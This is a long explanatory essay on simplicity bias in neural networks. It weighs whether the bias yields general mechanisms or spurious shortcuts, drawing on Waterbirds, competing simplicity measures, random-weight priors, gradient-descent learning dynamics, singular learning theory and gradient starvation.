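# Simplicity bias in deep networks: does it favour general mechanisms or spurious shortcuts?

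## What simplicity bias is and how simplicity is measured

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions when many functions fit the same training data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the known answers on a set of examples. For a network of any practical size, an enormous number of weight settings will do that, and the resulting functions can give different outputs on almost any input outside the training set. Researchers disagree about whether a bias towards the simple functions helps or hurts, and part of the disagreement is about what "simple" means.

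In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds, a dataset for training classifiers to tell water birds from land birds. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto landscapes from another. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the water birds in the training images appear on water and 95% of the land birds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land.

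Two rules do well on these images. One uses the bird's features (feet, bill, plumage). The other uses only the background, which gives the right answer 95% of the time. A large network can memorise the exceptions to the background rule and reach 100%, so training accuracy can't distinguish it from a network that uses the bird rule. The two rules give different answers for a new photograph of a water bird on land. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network, and got 100% accuracy on the training images for all four combinations of bird and background. On new images, accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst combination, which is roughly what one would expect from a network that relies heavily on the background.

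### The basic terms

A *feature* is a property of the input that a model can use to predict the output. In Waterbirds, the background is one feature and the shape of the bill is another. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, describes features using two quantities from earlier work. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the label, measured as the fraction of training examples on which the two agree. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. The background in Waterbirds has a predictivity of 0.95 in training, but this drops to 0.5, or chance level, in a test set that splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water.

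A *shortcut* is a rule that predicts well on the training distribution (the mix of cases the training examples come from) but fails when an incidental correlation no longer holds. A *general mechanism* is a rule that follows how the outputs arise, so it keeps working when conditions change. In Waterbirds, the bird's species determines the label, so recognising species is a general mechanism, while recognising lakes is a shortcut.

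A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. In-distribution generalisation means performing correctly on new examples from the training distribution, while *out-of-distribution generalisation* means performing correctly under a shift. Models are usually tested on a random held-out part of the data, which measures only in-distribution generalisation, so a model that relies on a shortcut can easily pass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons in which the stars are always in one pair of corners and the moons in the other. A model could separate the two classes by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The intended rule depends on what people want, which can't be determined from the training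 pictures.

An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learning method produce one function rather than another when both fit the training data. It can come from the network's architecture, the optimisation procedure, or an added penalty on large weights. Simplicity bias is the inductive bias of neural networks towards functions that are simple by some stated measure.

### No free lunch

A learner with no bias toward any function over another cannot predict outputs it has not seen. Consider functions that take seven bits and return one bit. There are 128 possible inputs. If the learner is given the correct outputs for 64 of them, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) still fit, because the other 64 outputs can be filled in any way. For any unseen input, exactly half of those functions return 0 and half return 1. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested such a learner in *Do deep neural networks have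 an inbuilt Occam's razor?* It picked at random among the functions that fit and did no better than chance.

David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem generalises this. Averaged over all possible target functions, no learner beats another on unseen cases. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) note in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that every learner averages 50% accuracy on problems with two possible labels. A network that beats chance on bird photographs must do worse than chance on some other targets, and its success on the birds depends on how well its bias matches the problem.

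The no free lunch theorem has two limits. First, it averages over every possible labelling with equal weight, and nearly all of those labellings look random. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems are very different, although how far this justifies a preference for simplicity is contested. Second, the theorem concerns unseen cases of the same problem, not distribution shift. A learner whose bias suits Waterbirds as sampled may still fail when the pairing of birds and backgrounds changes.

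### Measures of simplicity

There is no agreed definition of "simple". The literature contains at least five families of measures.

The most geometric measure uses the decision boundary, the border between regions of input space that a classifier labels differently. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines the simplicity of a feature by the minimum number of linear pieces the boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if a single point on a line separates the positive examples from the negatives, and four if positives and negatives alternate in five slabs. The definition is exact, but the number is hard to compute outside purpose-built datasets.

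*Frequency* describes how quickly a function's output oscillates as its input varies. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, evaluate a network on a regular grid of inputs, break the result into waves with a Fourier transform, and average the frequencies, weighting each by the size of its wave, so a smoothly varying function scores low. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, apply frequency to the images instead. They split the images into gradual changes and fine detail, and compare how strongly a network's output responds to each. A network could be simple by one of these measures but not the other.

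For Boolean functions, whose inputs are strings of bits, theorists have cleaner tools. Write each bit as +1 or −1. Every Boolean function then has a unique expansion as a weighted sum of products of bits:

f(x) = Σ_S c_S · ∏_{i∈S} x_i

where S runs over all subsets of the bits. The *degree* of f is the number of bits in the largest product whose weight c_S isn't zero. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) frames simplicity bias in exactly these terms, as a preference for products of few bits. *Sensitivity* is the expected number of bits whose individual flip changes the output. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, write it as

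I[f] = Σ_i Pr[ f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped) ]

with x a uniformly random string.

In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) define a counterpart of degree for ordinary networks, called the *effective degree*. They draw a straight line between two data points, fit polynomials of increasing order to the network's output along that line, and add up the orders, each weighted by the size of its coefficient. They then average this sum over many pairs of points.

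*Weight norm* measures the overall size of the weights, for instance as the sum of their squares. One reason to treat a small norm as a form of simplicity is that many training recipes shrink the weights a little at every step (weight decay), and this tends to improve generalisation. Another is a theorem in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) about networks that apply the same block of layers repeatedly and store each weight at a fixed precision. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes f. Musat proves that the smallest suitably scaled weight norm of any such network computing f approaches K(f) / log₂ K(f) as K(f) grows. The proof converts a network with a small norm into a short program by listing the nonzero weights and their positions. It also converts programs into networks, by packing a program into the pattern of which weights are nonzero.

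The theorem concerns the smallest norm that would suffice, and a trained network's norm may be far from it. Zhang and colleagues trained an image network, ResNet18, under 27 different settings and compared each measure with the gap between training and test accuracy. As the gap grew, effective degree tended to rise and weight norm tended to fall. Simpler networks therefore tended to generalise better if simplicity meant low effective degree, but worse if it meant low weight norm.

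K(f) itself, the *Kolmogorov complexity*, belongs to the last family, *description length*: the number of bits needed to write down a model, or a model together with the data it leaves unexplained. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use stand-ins. Mingard and colleagues write out a Boolean function's outputs as one long string and apply a Lempel–Ziv measure, which builds a dictionary of the patterns in the string and counts the entries. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use a two-part code, in which the total cost of a model p is

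L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x)

The first term is the length of the model. The second is the number of bits needed to record the labels y given the model's predictions from the inputs x. The model's length is estimated by prequential coding, which encodes the labels in sequence, predicting each with a model trained on the earlier ones.

In Waterbirds, a code that predicts the label from the background and treats that prediction as right 95% of the time needs about 0.29 bits per label, or roughly 1,370 bits for the 4,795 training images. A perfect bird rule needs no bits for the labels. The bird rule therefore gives the shorter total description if writing it down takes less than about 1,370 bits more than writing down the background rule. Whether it does is unknown, because nobody knows a short program for either rule.

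### Where the measures disagree

The parity of ten bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. A one-line program can compute it by adding the bits and taking the remainder after division by two, so parity is very simple when measured by description length.

In the ±1 notation, parity on ten bits is a single product of all ten, so its degree is 10, the highest a function of ten bits can have. Its sensitivity is also 10, because flipping any bit of any input flips the answer. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) explains that no weighted sum of functions that each leave out at least one bit can approximate parity better than chance.

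"Copy the first bit" is simple on both counts. Its program is trivial, its degree is 1, and only one bit ever matters.

Degree and sensitivity can also disagree. The AND function, which returns 1 only if every bit is 1, has the same degree as parity, but *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) notes that AND is much easier to compute. Sensitivity distinguishes the two. Flipping a bit changes the AND of ten bits only when the other nine are all 1, which has probability 1/512, so the sensitivity summed over all ten bits is 10/512.

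Description length has its own weakness in that it depends on the language of the description. *An Empirical Investigation Into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning* shows this for parity, using if-then rules. Parity of five bits takes 16 rules in a flat list, but 8 if the rules can define intermediate concepts. By the same formulas, parity of ten bits takes 512 rules in a flat list and 18 with intermediate concepts.

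| Measure | Copy the first bit | AND of ten bits | Parity of ten bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 1 | about 0.02 | 10 |
| Flat if-then rules | 1 | 1 | 512 |
| Shortest program | very short | very short | very short |

Parity is an extreme case of disagreement between the measures. Teney and colleagues found that frequency, polynomial order and compressibility correlated closely across networks with random weights, and Paren expects most of the measures to agree outside carefully constructed functions. But the disagreement does show up in real networks. Mingard and colleagues drew 10⁸ random weight settings for a network with five input bits and never got the function whose outputs are 1001 repeated eight times, even though that string compresses well. With the inputs in counting order, this function returns 1 when the last two bits agree, which is two-bit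 parity with its answer inverted.

One can avoid this disagreement by instead measuring availability, or how easily networks extract a feature. But the claim that "networks learn the most available features first" is then almost true by definition.

Some of the dispute over simplicity bias arises because the two sides measure simplicity differently. Suppose the label is the parity of ten bits, and an eleventh bit agrees with the label 95% of the time. Parity is the general mechanism, and the eleventh bit is a shortcut like the background in Waterbirds. By degree or sensitivity, copying the eleventh bit is far simpler. By description length, parity is simpler given a few thousand examples, because its one-line program is much shorter than a list of the copying rule's mistakes. A researcher who measures simplicity by linear pieces, as Shah and colleagues do, will expect a simplicity-biased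 network to take the shortcut, while one who uses Kolmogorov complexity, as Goldblum and colleagues do, may well expect it to learn parity.

### The two views

On one view, simplicity bias makes networks rely on the predictive feature that is easiest to extract and leave harder features unused, even when those predict just as well. For example, a bird classifier might identify waterbirds by the water in the background, then fail when the birds are on land.

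On the other view, simplicity bias is a large part of why networks generalise at all, because real data come from compact processes and the shortest description of enough data tends to match the process that produced them. The same bias then leads networks to learn general algorithms, to model internally what produced the data, and to pick up new tasks from a few examples in a prompt.

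## Why neural networks favour simple functions

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to lower the loss, the measure of error on the training examples. The common version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy. *SimBa* (2024), a paper on network design for reinforcement learning, reports that researchers first thought this noise steered networks towards simpler solutions, and that later studies found a simplicity bias in the architecture as well. Both explanations are still held, and each accounts for observations that the other doesn't.

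### Random weights mostly give simple functions

Once a network's architecture is fixed, each setting of its weights θ gives one function f_θ. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call this correspondence the *parameter–function map*. Many weight settings give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. An untrained network's *prior*, P(f), is the probability that randomly drawn weights give the function f.

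Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the prior of a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Each hidden unit was a ReLU, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. With 128 possible inputs, there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If they were all equally likely, no sample of practical size would contain the same one twice. In samples of up to 10¹⁰ weight settings, some functions appeared many times. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. By that law, the most common function appears about once in 89 draws and the rarest about once in 3 × 10⁴⁰. All the common functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, the dictionary-based stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity.

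An argument from information theory explains why common functions have to be simple. Suppose a sender wants to tell a receiver which function a random draw produced, and both know the architecture and how the weights are distributed. They can agree on a code that gives common functions short codewords, of about −log₂ P(f) bits. Anyone who knows the architecture can decode the message, and an architecture takes few bits to describe. The codeword plus that short description is therefore a description of f, so a function with a high probability must have a short description. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a version of this result with a computable complexity measure K̃:

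P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b)

where a and b depend on the map but not on f.

This upper bound prevents complex functions from being common, but it doesn't make any simple function common. A map that gave all 2¹²⁸ functions equal probability would also satisfy it, so the evidence that the prior is lopsided comes from the sampling experiments. The bound also allows for simple functions that networks almost never produce, such as the inverted two-bit parity, which did not appear in 10⁸ draws.

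### Whether the bias is strong enough

A prior that favours each simple function over each complex one can still produce mostly complex functions, because there are so many more of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that the prior of an ordinary network falls with complexity at just the rate needed to offset this growth. If each function of complexity K has a probability near 2^(−K), their total probability is about the same for every K.

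If the bias were slightly weaker, with the prior falling as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability of all functions of complexity K would grow as 2^(0.2K). Functions of complexity 120 would together be 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as functions of complexity 20. A learner with that prior would have many more ways to fit the training data with needlessly complicated functions.

Mingard and colleagues tested the idea by changing the prior. They used networks of tanh units, which have an S-shaped response, because the prior of a ReLU network barely depends on the size of its random weights. The networks had ten layers of 40 units and were given the same seven-bit problem, with starting weights drawn from a bell curve of standard deviation σ. At σ = 1, the prior resembled that of a ReLU network, and all levels of complexity were about equally likely. At σ = 8, the simplest functions were still,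 by their estimate, some 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but random draws almost always gave complex functions.

They then trained both networks to zero error on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 different starting points, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the σ = 8 network did much worse. The function it learned was typically more complex than the target, while the σ = 1 network's was typically simpler. On very complex targets both did badly, as expected from the no-free-lunch theorem.

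In a variation, they discarded every solution above a maximum complexity, then gradually raised that maximum. Once it passed the target's complexity, the error of an unbiased learner grew steadily, while that of the σ = 1 network hardly changed. Access to complex functions does little harm if the prior gives them low probability, which helps explain why networks with far more weights than training examples can still generalise.

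There is an obvious objection. Larger starting weights also change how training proceeds, so perhaps gradient descent caused the difference. To check, Mingard and colleagues calculated what a learner without gradient descent would do. This learner draws weights at random and keeps only those that fit the training set S. By Bayes' rule, it ends up with the function f with probability

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

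if f fits S, and zero otherwise, where P(S) is the probability that random weights fit S. They couldn't compute this function by function, so they grouped functions by complexity and approximated. The predicted complexities closely matched those of the functions that SGD found, for both networks, three targets and several sizes of training set. The optimiser seems to have mattered little here.

The evidence from larger problems is less direct. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), networks with larger starting weights or more layers of tanh units generalised worse. On MNIST, randomly drawn networks with larger weights also computed more complex functions. The gap between the networks narrowed when Mingard and colleagues corrupted a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels, which makes the target more complex. But they could not calculate the full Bayesian prediction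 for problems of this size. They also did not manage to make any network much more biased towards simplicity than usual, so these experiments don't establish whether the usual strength of the bias is best.

Teney and colleagues, whose *Neural Redshift* measured the frequency content of untrained networks, found the same dependence on components. Random ReLU networks gave smooth, slowly varying functions almost regardless of the size of their weights. With other activation functions, large weights could produce rapidly oscillating functions. Residual connections, which let a layer's input skip past it, and layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, also pushed towards simplicity. They concluded that neural networks have no inherent simplicity bias and that an architecture could be built to favour almost any level of complexity. The bias therefore results from design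 choices, though mostly unintentionally. *SimBa* deliberately combined normalisation and residual connections to strengthen the simplicity bias of reinforcement-learning networks, and other researchers have made the activation function itself learnable.

### What gradient descent learns first

The prior describes where training could end, but not how it gets there. Networks reliably learn some parts of a function before others. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes the best-known case, *spectral bias*, in which networks often fit the slowly varying (low-frequency) parts of a target before the rapidly varying ones. For example, a network learning a gentle curve with fine ripples will usually fit the curve before the ripples.

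The cleanest explanation concerns extremely wide networks, whose individual weights hardly change during training. Such a network behaves like kernel regression, in which a fixed function, the kernel, measures how similar two inputs are. The kernel has characteristic patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with an associated number κ. When gradient descent minimises squared error in small steps, the error along each pattern shrinks as e^(−κt), where t is training time. If one pattern has ten times the κ of another, the network therefore removes 99% of its error ten times sooner. For common architectures, *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) notes in its review of earlier work that these patterns are strongly biased towards simplicity. Because the architecture determines the kernel, it also determines which patterns gradient descent learns quickly, so in this limit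 it is hard to separate explanations based on architecture from those based on gradient descent.

Networks that start from very small weights behave differently, because their weights have to grow a long way before the output is noticeable. A two-layer linear network, which has no activation function, is enough to show the effect. Assume standardised, uncorrelated inputs and at least two outputs, and suppose the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs has singular values 4 and 1. This means that one direction in the input predicts one direction in the output with strength 4, and a separate pair of directions is linked with strength 1. For each link the network needs a first-layer weight u and a second-layer weight v whose product reaches the strength s. Under gradient descent with tiny steps,

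du/dt = (s − uv)·v  and  dv/dt = (s − uv)·u

While both weights are tiny, s − uv is almost exactly s, so both grow as e^(st). If every weight starts at 0.0001, the product uv reaches half its final value at t ≈ 2.5 for the stronger link and at t ≈ 9.2 for the weaker one, which takes roughly four times as long. At t ≈ 2.5 the weaker link's weights are still about 0.001. The loss drops, stays flat for a long stretch, then drops again. During the flat stretch the network computes a rank-one map (one with a single direction), which is simpler than the target.

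Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, prove a general version of this early-growth result and explain the flat stretches, which occur when the network passes near a *saddle point*. This is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero although the loss could still fall in some direction. They show that any stationary solution of a narrow network also exists in every wider network of the same type. A wide network can therefore stay near a one-unit solution for a while, then move towards a two-unit solution, and so on. A function is "simple" here if the architecture can express it with few units. This means low rank in a linear network, few bends in a ReLU network, and few attention heads (the components that combine information from different positions in the input) in a transformer-style network.

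The stages don't always have the same cause. In the linear network, they arise because some links in the data are stronger than others. In a simplified attention network, they arise from random differences in the starting weights, because units grow faster than exponentially and the largest becomes much larger than the rest. Zhang, Saxe and Latham illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v². A unit that starts at 0.02 reaches 1 at t = 49, when a unit that started at 0.01 has reached only about 0.02. Adding heads to the attention network shortens the flat stretches, because the best-placed heads start closer together, whereas widening a linear network changes little.

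Networks don't always learn in stages, strongest direction first. If all the singular values are equal, a linear network learns every direction at once after the initial wait. Larger starting weights shorten the flat stretches. Tanh networks probably don't follow the sequence in general, because weights that approximately lie along one direction don't stay that way as training continues. Even with small starting weights, the strongest feature isn't always learned first. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) analyses deep networks with smooth activation functions and a single output, and finds that they leave the first saddle by learning several features of the target together, in proportions fixed beforehand.

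Their main result concerns how long the first wait lasts. If r layers start with weights of size ε and the rest start at ordinary size, the waiting time is proportional to

- 1/Γ when r = 1
- log(1/ε)/Γ when r = 2
- ε^(−(r−2))/Γ when r is 3 or more

where Γ is the overall strength of the linear correlation between input and output. With ε = 0.01 and the constants left aside, going from two small layers to four raises the wait from about 4.6 units to 10,000. A feature with a weak correlation can easily miss the end of training altogether.

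*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) shows that the fastest way out of the first saddle also favours low rank. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value of the weights is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other. This guarantee is fairly weak at realistic depths, since the factor reaches 2 only at layer 16.

### From learning order to a lasting bias

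In the linear example, the network learns the weaker link with enough training, so it ends up with the full function and the bias disappears. For the bias to persist after training, something else must prevent the network from ever learning the complex part. Several proofs show how this can happen, all of them for networks with a single hidden layer.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, consider classification with many features that are independent of one another once the label is known. One feature separates the classes with a single cut-off, and at least one other separates them just as perfectly but needs a nonlinear boundary. Morwani and colleagues prove that, if training converges, an infinitely wide ReLU network depends only on the first feature, however many of the others there are. The proof uses an earlier result that such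 training leads to the classifier with the largest margin, meaning the greatest confidence on its least certain example for a given total size of weights. Here that classifier has just two neurons, and both depend on the single-cut-off feature.

The assumptions are strong, so the study also included real images. A pretrained ResNet-50 turned each Waterbirds photograph into 2,048 numbers, and a network with 100 hidden units, trained on those numbers, classified 91.9% of the photographs correctly. A projection of the numbers onto only three dimensions almost entirely determined its answers. Keeping that projection and taking everything else from another randomly chosen photograph only reduced accuracy to 91.5%. A second network trained on what the first had not used also classified well, so that information was useful too.

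Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, drop the requirement that a single cut-off must work. Their starting point is that when all the weights are tiny, the network's output is near zero and the neurons don't influence one another. Each neuron, with input weights v, is then governed by the same function of the data,

G(v) = (1/2n) · Σ y_i · φ(v·x_i)

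where n is the number of training examples, y_i is the label (+1 or −1) of example x_i, and φ is a smoothed ReLU. G measures how well the neuron's response lines up with the labels. Neurons pointing where G is most extreme grow fastest, and the rest stay negligible. The network therefore acts like a much smaller one, whose size depends on the data and not on how many neurons it has.

This result holds for nearly any dataset, but only while the weights are still small. Tsoy and Konstantinov follow training to its end on data arranged like XOR, or two-bit parity, with positive examples clustered around two opposite points and negative examples around two others. On this data, the network keeps only the four directions it found early in training. This part of the proof assumes that a four-neuron network converges in a particular way, which they checked by experiment but did not prove. In a test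 with 4,096 neurons, almost all lined up along the four predicted directions, and the few that didn't had smaller weights.

Both results concern networks that can classify the whole training set with the features they learned early. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, found a case in which training stops at a simple function that does not fit the training data, although the network is large enough to fit them. In their setting, outputs are a linear function of d inputs plus random noise. They prove that once the number of examples exceeds a threshold of order d³ log d, a network of any width with small starting weights ends up close to ordinary least squares, the linear fit that minimises squared error, and never goes on to fit the noise.

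This again happens because neurons change direction while their weights are small and grow only later. With plenty of data, they can turn in only two directions, along the true slope or opposite it. Once they have turned, none point in the other directions needed to fit individual noisy points. With little data, neurons can turn in many directions, and the network fits every point, including the noise.

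The proof needs some artificial conditions on the inputs and starting weights, which Boursier and Flammarion dropped in their experiments. With five inputs and 10,000 neurons, the threshold was near 3,000 examples. At 500 examples, the network fitted the noise, and only 31% of its neurons closely matched the least-squares direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.9). At 5,000 examples, 91% did, and the error on new data was close to the unavoidable noise, although a few neurons still fitted a handful of points. Because the target here is linear, the simple function is also the right one, so failing to fit the training set only helps. The theorem does not guarantee this benefit when the true function is more complicated.

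### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a third account. Like the argument from random weights, it concerns the volume of weight space that a solution occupies, but it also allows for solutions that fit imperfectly. Consider a Bayesian learner that starts with a distribution over weights and updates it on n training examples. The posterior probability of a region of weight space depends on its *free energy*, F, with lower values being more probable:

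F ≈ n·L + λ·log n

L is the loss per example at the best point in the region, and λ is the *learning coefficient*. The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the best is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so a larger λ means this volume shrinks faster as ε decreases.

For a model with one weight w and a loss of w², the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum satisfy |w| ≤ ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, it is flatter near the minimum, the condition becomes |w| ≤ ε^(1/4), and λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2 wide. The formula contains log n because with n examples we can only distinguish losses that differ by at least about 1/n. Setting ε to 1/n gives an acceptable volume of about (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that is λ log n.

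In a classical statistical model, the learning coefficient λ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it can be far smaller. For example, if a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. A function that needs only a few units leaves many weights free in this way, so low λ tends to go with simplicity. The learning coefficient is also a more careful measure of flatness than curvature. Valle Pérez and colleagues mention the known problem that rescaling the weights can make a flat solution sharp when flatness is measured by curvature, whereas λ doesn't change under a smooth, reversible change of coordinates.

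At equal loss, the solution with the lower λ is more probable, and its advantage grows with the amount of data. At n = 10,000, a difference of 1 in λ makes it 10,000 times as probable. When the losses differ, the more probable solution depends on n. For example, if a complex solution has a loss lower by 0.01 per example but a λ higher by 10, then at 1,000 examples its lower loss adds 10 to its relative log probability and its higher λ subtracts 69, so the simple solution is far more probable. The two are equally probable at about 9,100 examples, and beyond that the complex one is more probable. The two-part code of Marty and colleagues makes the same kind of trade-off, between the bits needed to describe the model and the bits needed to describe the data using the model.

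The formula describes an idealised Bayesian learner with a great deal of data. SGD differs from this learner and can get stuck in regions of parameter space where the posterior would place little probability. λ also measures simplicity relative to the architecture, so a function with a one-line program can have a high λ in a network that needs many finely tuned weights to express it.

### What would tell the accounts apart

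The accounts predict different results when one ingredient of training, such as the optimiser, changes and the others stay the same. If the prior is the main source of the bias towards simple functions, any method that finds weights fitting the data should generalise about equally well. Results so far mostly fit this prediction. Valle Pérez and colleagues point to networks that generalise well after training without gradients, and to comparisons in which plain and stochastic gradient descent differ by at most a few percentage points. The tanh experiments of Mingard and colleagues also support the prior-based account. At σ = 1, those networks found simple functions even though they started from ordinary-sized weights and are of a type that probably doesn't go through the saddle sequence.

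Varying the size of the starting weights gives a sharper test. In a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to each unit's input), doubling every weight multiplies the output by a positive number, so its sign stays the same. The prior for two-way classification is therefore identical at every scale, and an explanation based on the prior alone predicts that scale has no effect. The gradient-descent account predicts that smaller weights produce a stronger simplicity bias. Morwani and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the starting weights, one that lets the hidden layer adapt to the data and one under which it hardly changes. Waterbirds predictions depended on about three dimensions with the first and about six with the second. The simplicity bias did not need an adapting hidden layer, though it may have been somewhat stronger with one. The comparison is loose because they had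 to find the relevant dimensions by a different method in each case.

Only the gradient-descent account predicts that learning happens in a particular order, with long delays that depend on the starting weights and the strength of each correlation. It is also the natural explanation for Boursier and Flammarion's threshold. A learner that picks at random among functions with zero training error could never return the least-squares line on noisy data, because that line has nonzero training error.

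The free-energy formula also permits imperfect fits, but for a different reason. One could test which reason applies by starting the network from weights that already fit the noise. Gradient descent would stay there, since the gradient is zero, whereas a Bayesian learner would drift away if the region around the simpler solution had lower free energy. Unlike the prior alone, the formula also predicts that, with the architecture and optimiser held fixed, adding data should at some point change the favoured solution from a simple one with slightly higher loss to a complex one with lower loss.

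## The case that simplicity bias produces shortcuts

A bias towards simple functions does harm when the simplest function that fits the training data is the wrong one. Shah and colleagues, who measure simplicity by the number of linear pieces in a decision boundary, argue that the bias is so extreme that a network given one simple feature and many complex ones, all equally good at predicting the label, will use only the simple one. In their view, this helps explain why networks that do well on held-out data fail under distribution shift, and why tiny, carefully chosen changes to an input can change the prediction.

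### One simple feature among many complex ones

Each example in Shah and colleagues' main synthetic dataset has 50 features. The first is linear, with values between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so a single cut at zero separates the classes. The other 49 are "slab" features, in which the classes alternate across five slabs, so separating them takes four cuts. Any one of the 50 features predicts the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues also rotated the data at random, which mixes every feature into all 50 input numbers, so no single input corresponds to the linear feature.

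A large network could combine all 50 features, which would make it much harder to fool because an attacker would have to disturb many features at once. To see which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced some features of each test example with those of another example picked at random. This keeps the values realistic but breaks their link with the label. They measured AUC, a score for how well the network's outputs separate positive from negative examples, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

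Scrambling the linear feature reduced AUC to 0.5, while scrambling all the slab features left it at 1.00 and barely changed the network's outputs, so the network stayed about as confident as before. The same happened with fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and with one wide network trained on data with 249 slab features. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, which shows that the slabs were not too hard to learn.

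An image version stacks an MNIST digit on a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class pairs the digit zero with cars, and the other pairs the digit one with trucks. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone, and scrambling the photographs did not change their accuracy. The photographs were almost as informative as the digits, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, told these cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when there was no digit.

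Shah and colleagues also prove a theorem for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. One input, the linear one, is +1 or −1 and matches the label. Another is a three-slab feature, which is 0 for one class and ±1 for the other. The remaining d − 2 inputs are noise. After a bounded number of gradient steps, the network classifies almost perfectly, and its weights on the linear input are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab input. The slab weights barely move from their starting values.

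This is probably because, early in training, the gradient for each input roughly follows that input's correlation with the label. The linear input correlates perfectly, while the slab input has no correlation because its +1s and −1s cancel. The network soon classifies every example correctly using the linear input. The theorem uses hinge loss, which gives no gradient for examples already classified correctly by a set margin, so no gradient remains to train the slab weights.

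In these experiments the simple feature was as reliable as the others, so relying on it did not reduce accuracy on new data from the same distribution. In a further test, Shah and colleagues made this linear feature less reliable by giving 10% of the examples random values between −0.1 and 0.1 on it, regardless of their label. A threshold at zero correctly classifies the other 90% of examples and about half of these, so the linear feature allows at most 95% accuracy. Each of the other features had seven slabs and allowed 100% accuracy.

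Networks trained on the slab features alone reached 100% test accuracy. When the noisy linear feature was also present, they scored between 94.0% and 94.9%, and scrambling that feature reduced their accuracy to chance. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than the linear feature alone allows, so the networks must have fitted many of the ambiguous examples in some other way. This did not improve test accuracy, which suggests they memorised those examples. Simplicity bias is usually thought to help generalisation, but here it hurts even without a distribution shift.

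### Gradient starvation

The theorem's explanation depends on hinge loss, but most classifiers use cross-entropy loss, whose gradient never quite reaches zero. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, describe how a simple feature can still block the others. Let m be the network's output multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), so that m is large when the network is confidently right. The cross-entropy loss on that example is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient with respect to any weight contains the factor

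1 / (1 + e^m)

At the start of training, m is near 0 and the gradient factor is about 0.5. If a quickly learned feature raises m to 5 on most examples, the factor on those examples falls to 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. At m = 10 it is 0.000045. A slower feature may predict the label just as well, but its gradient contains the same factor, so it now learns extremely slowly. Only examples that the fast feature gets wrong still give a large gradient, and a big network can memorise a few of those.

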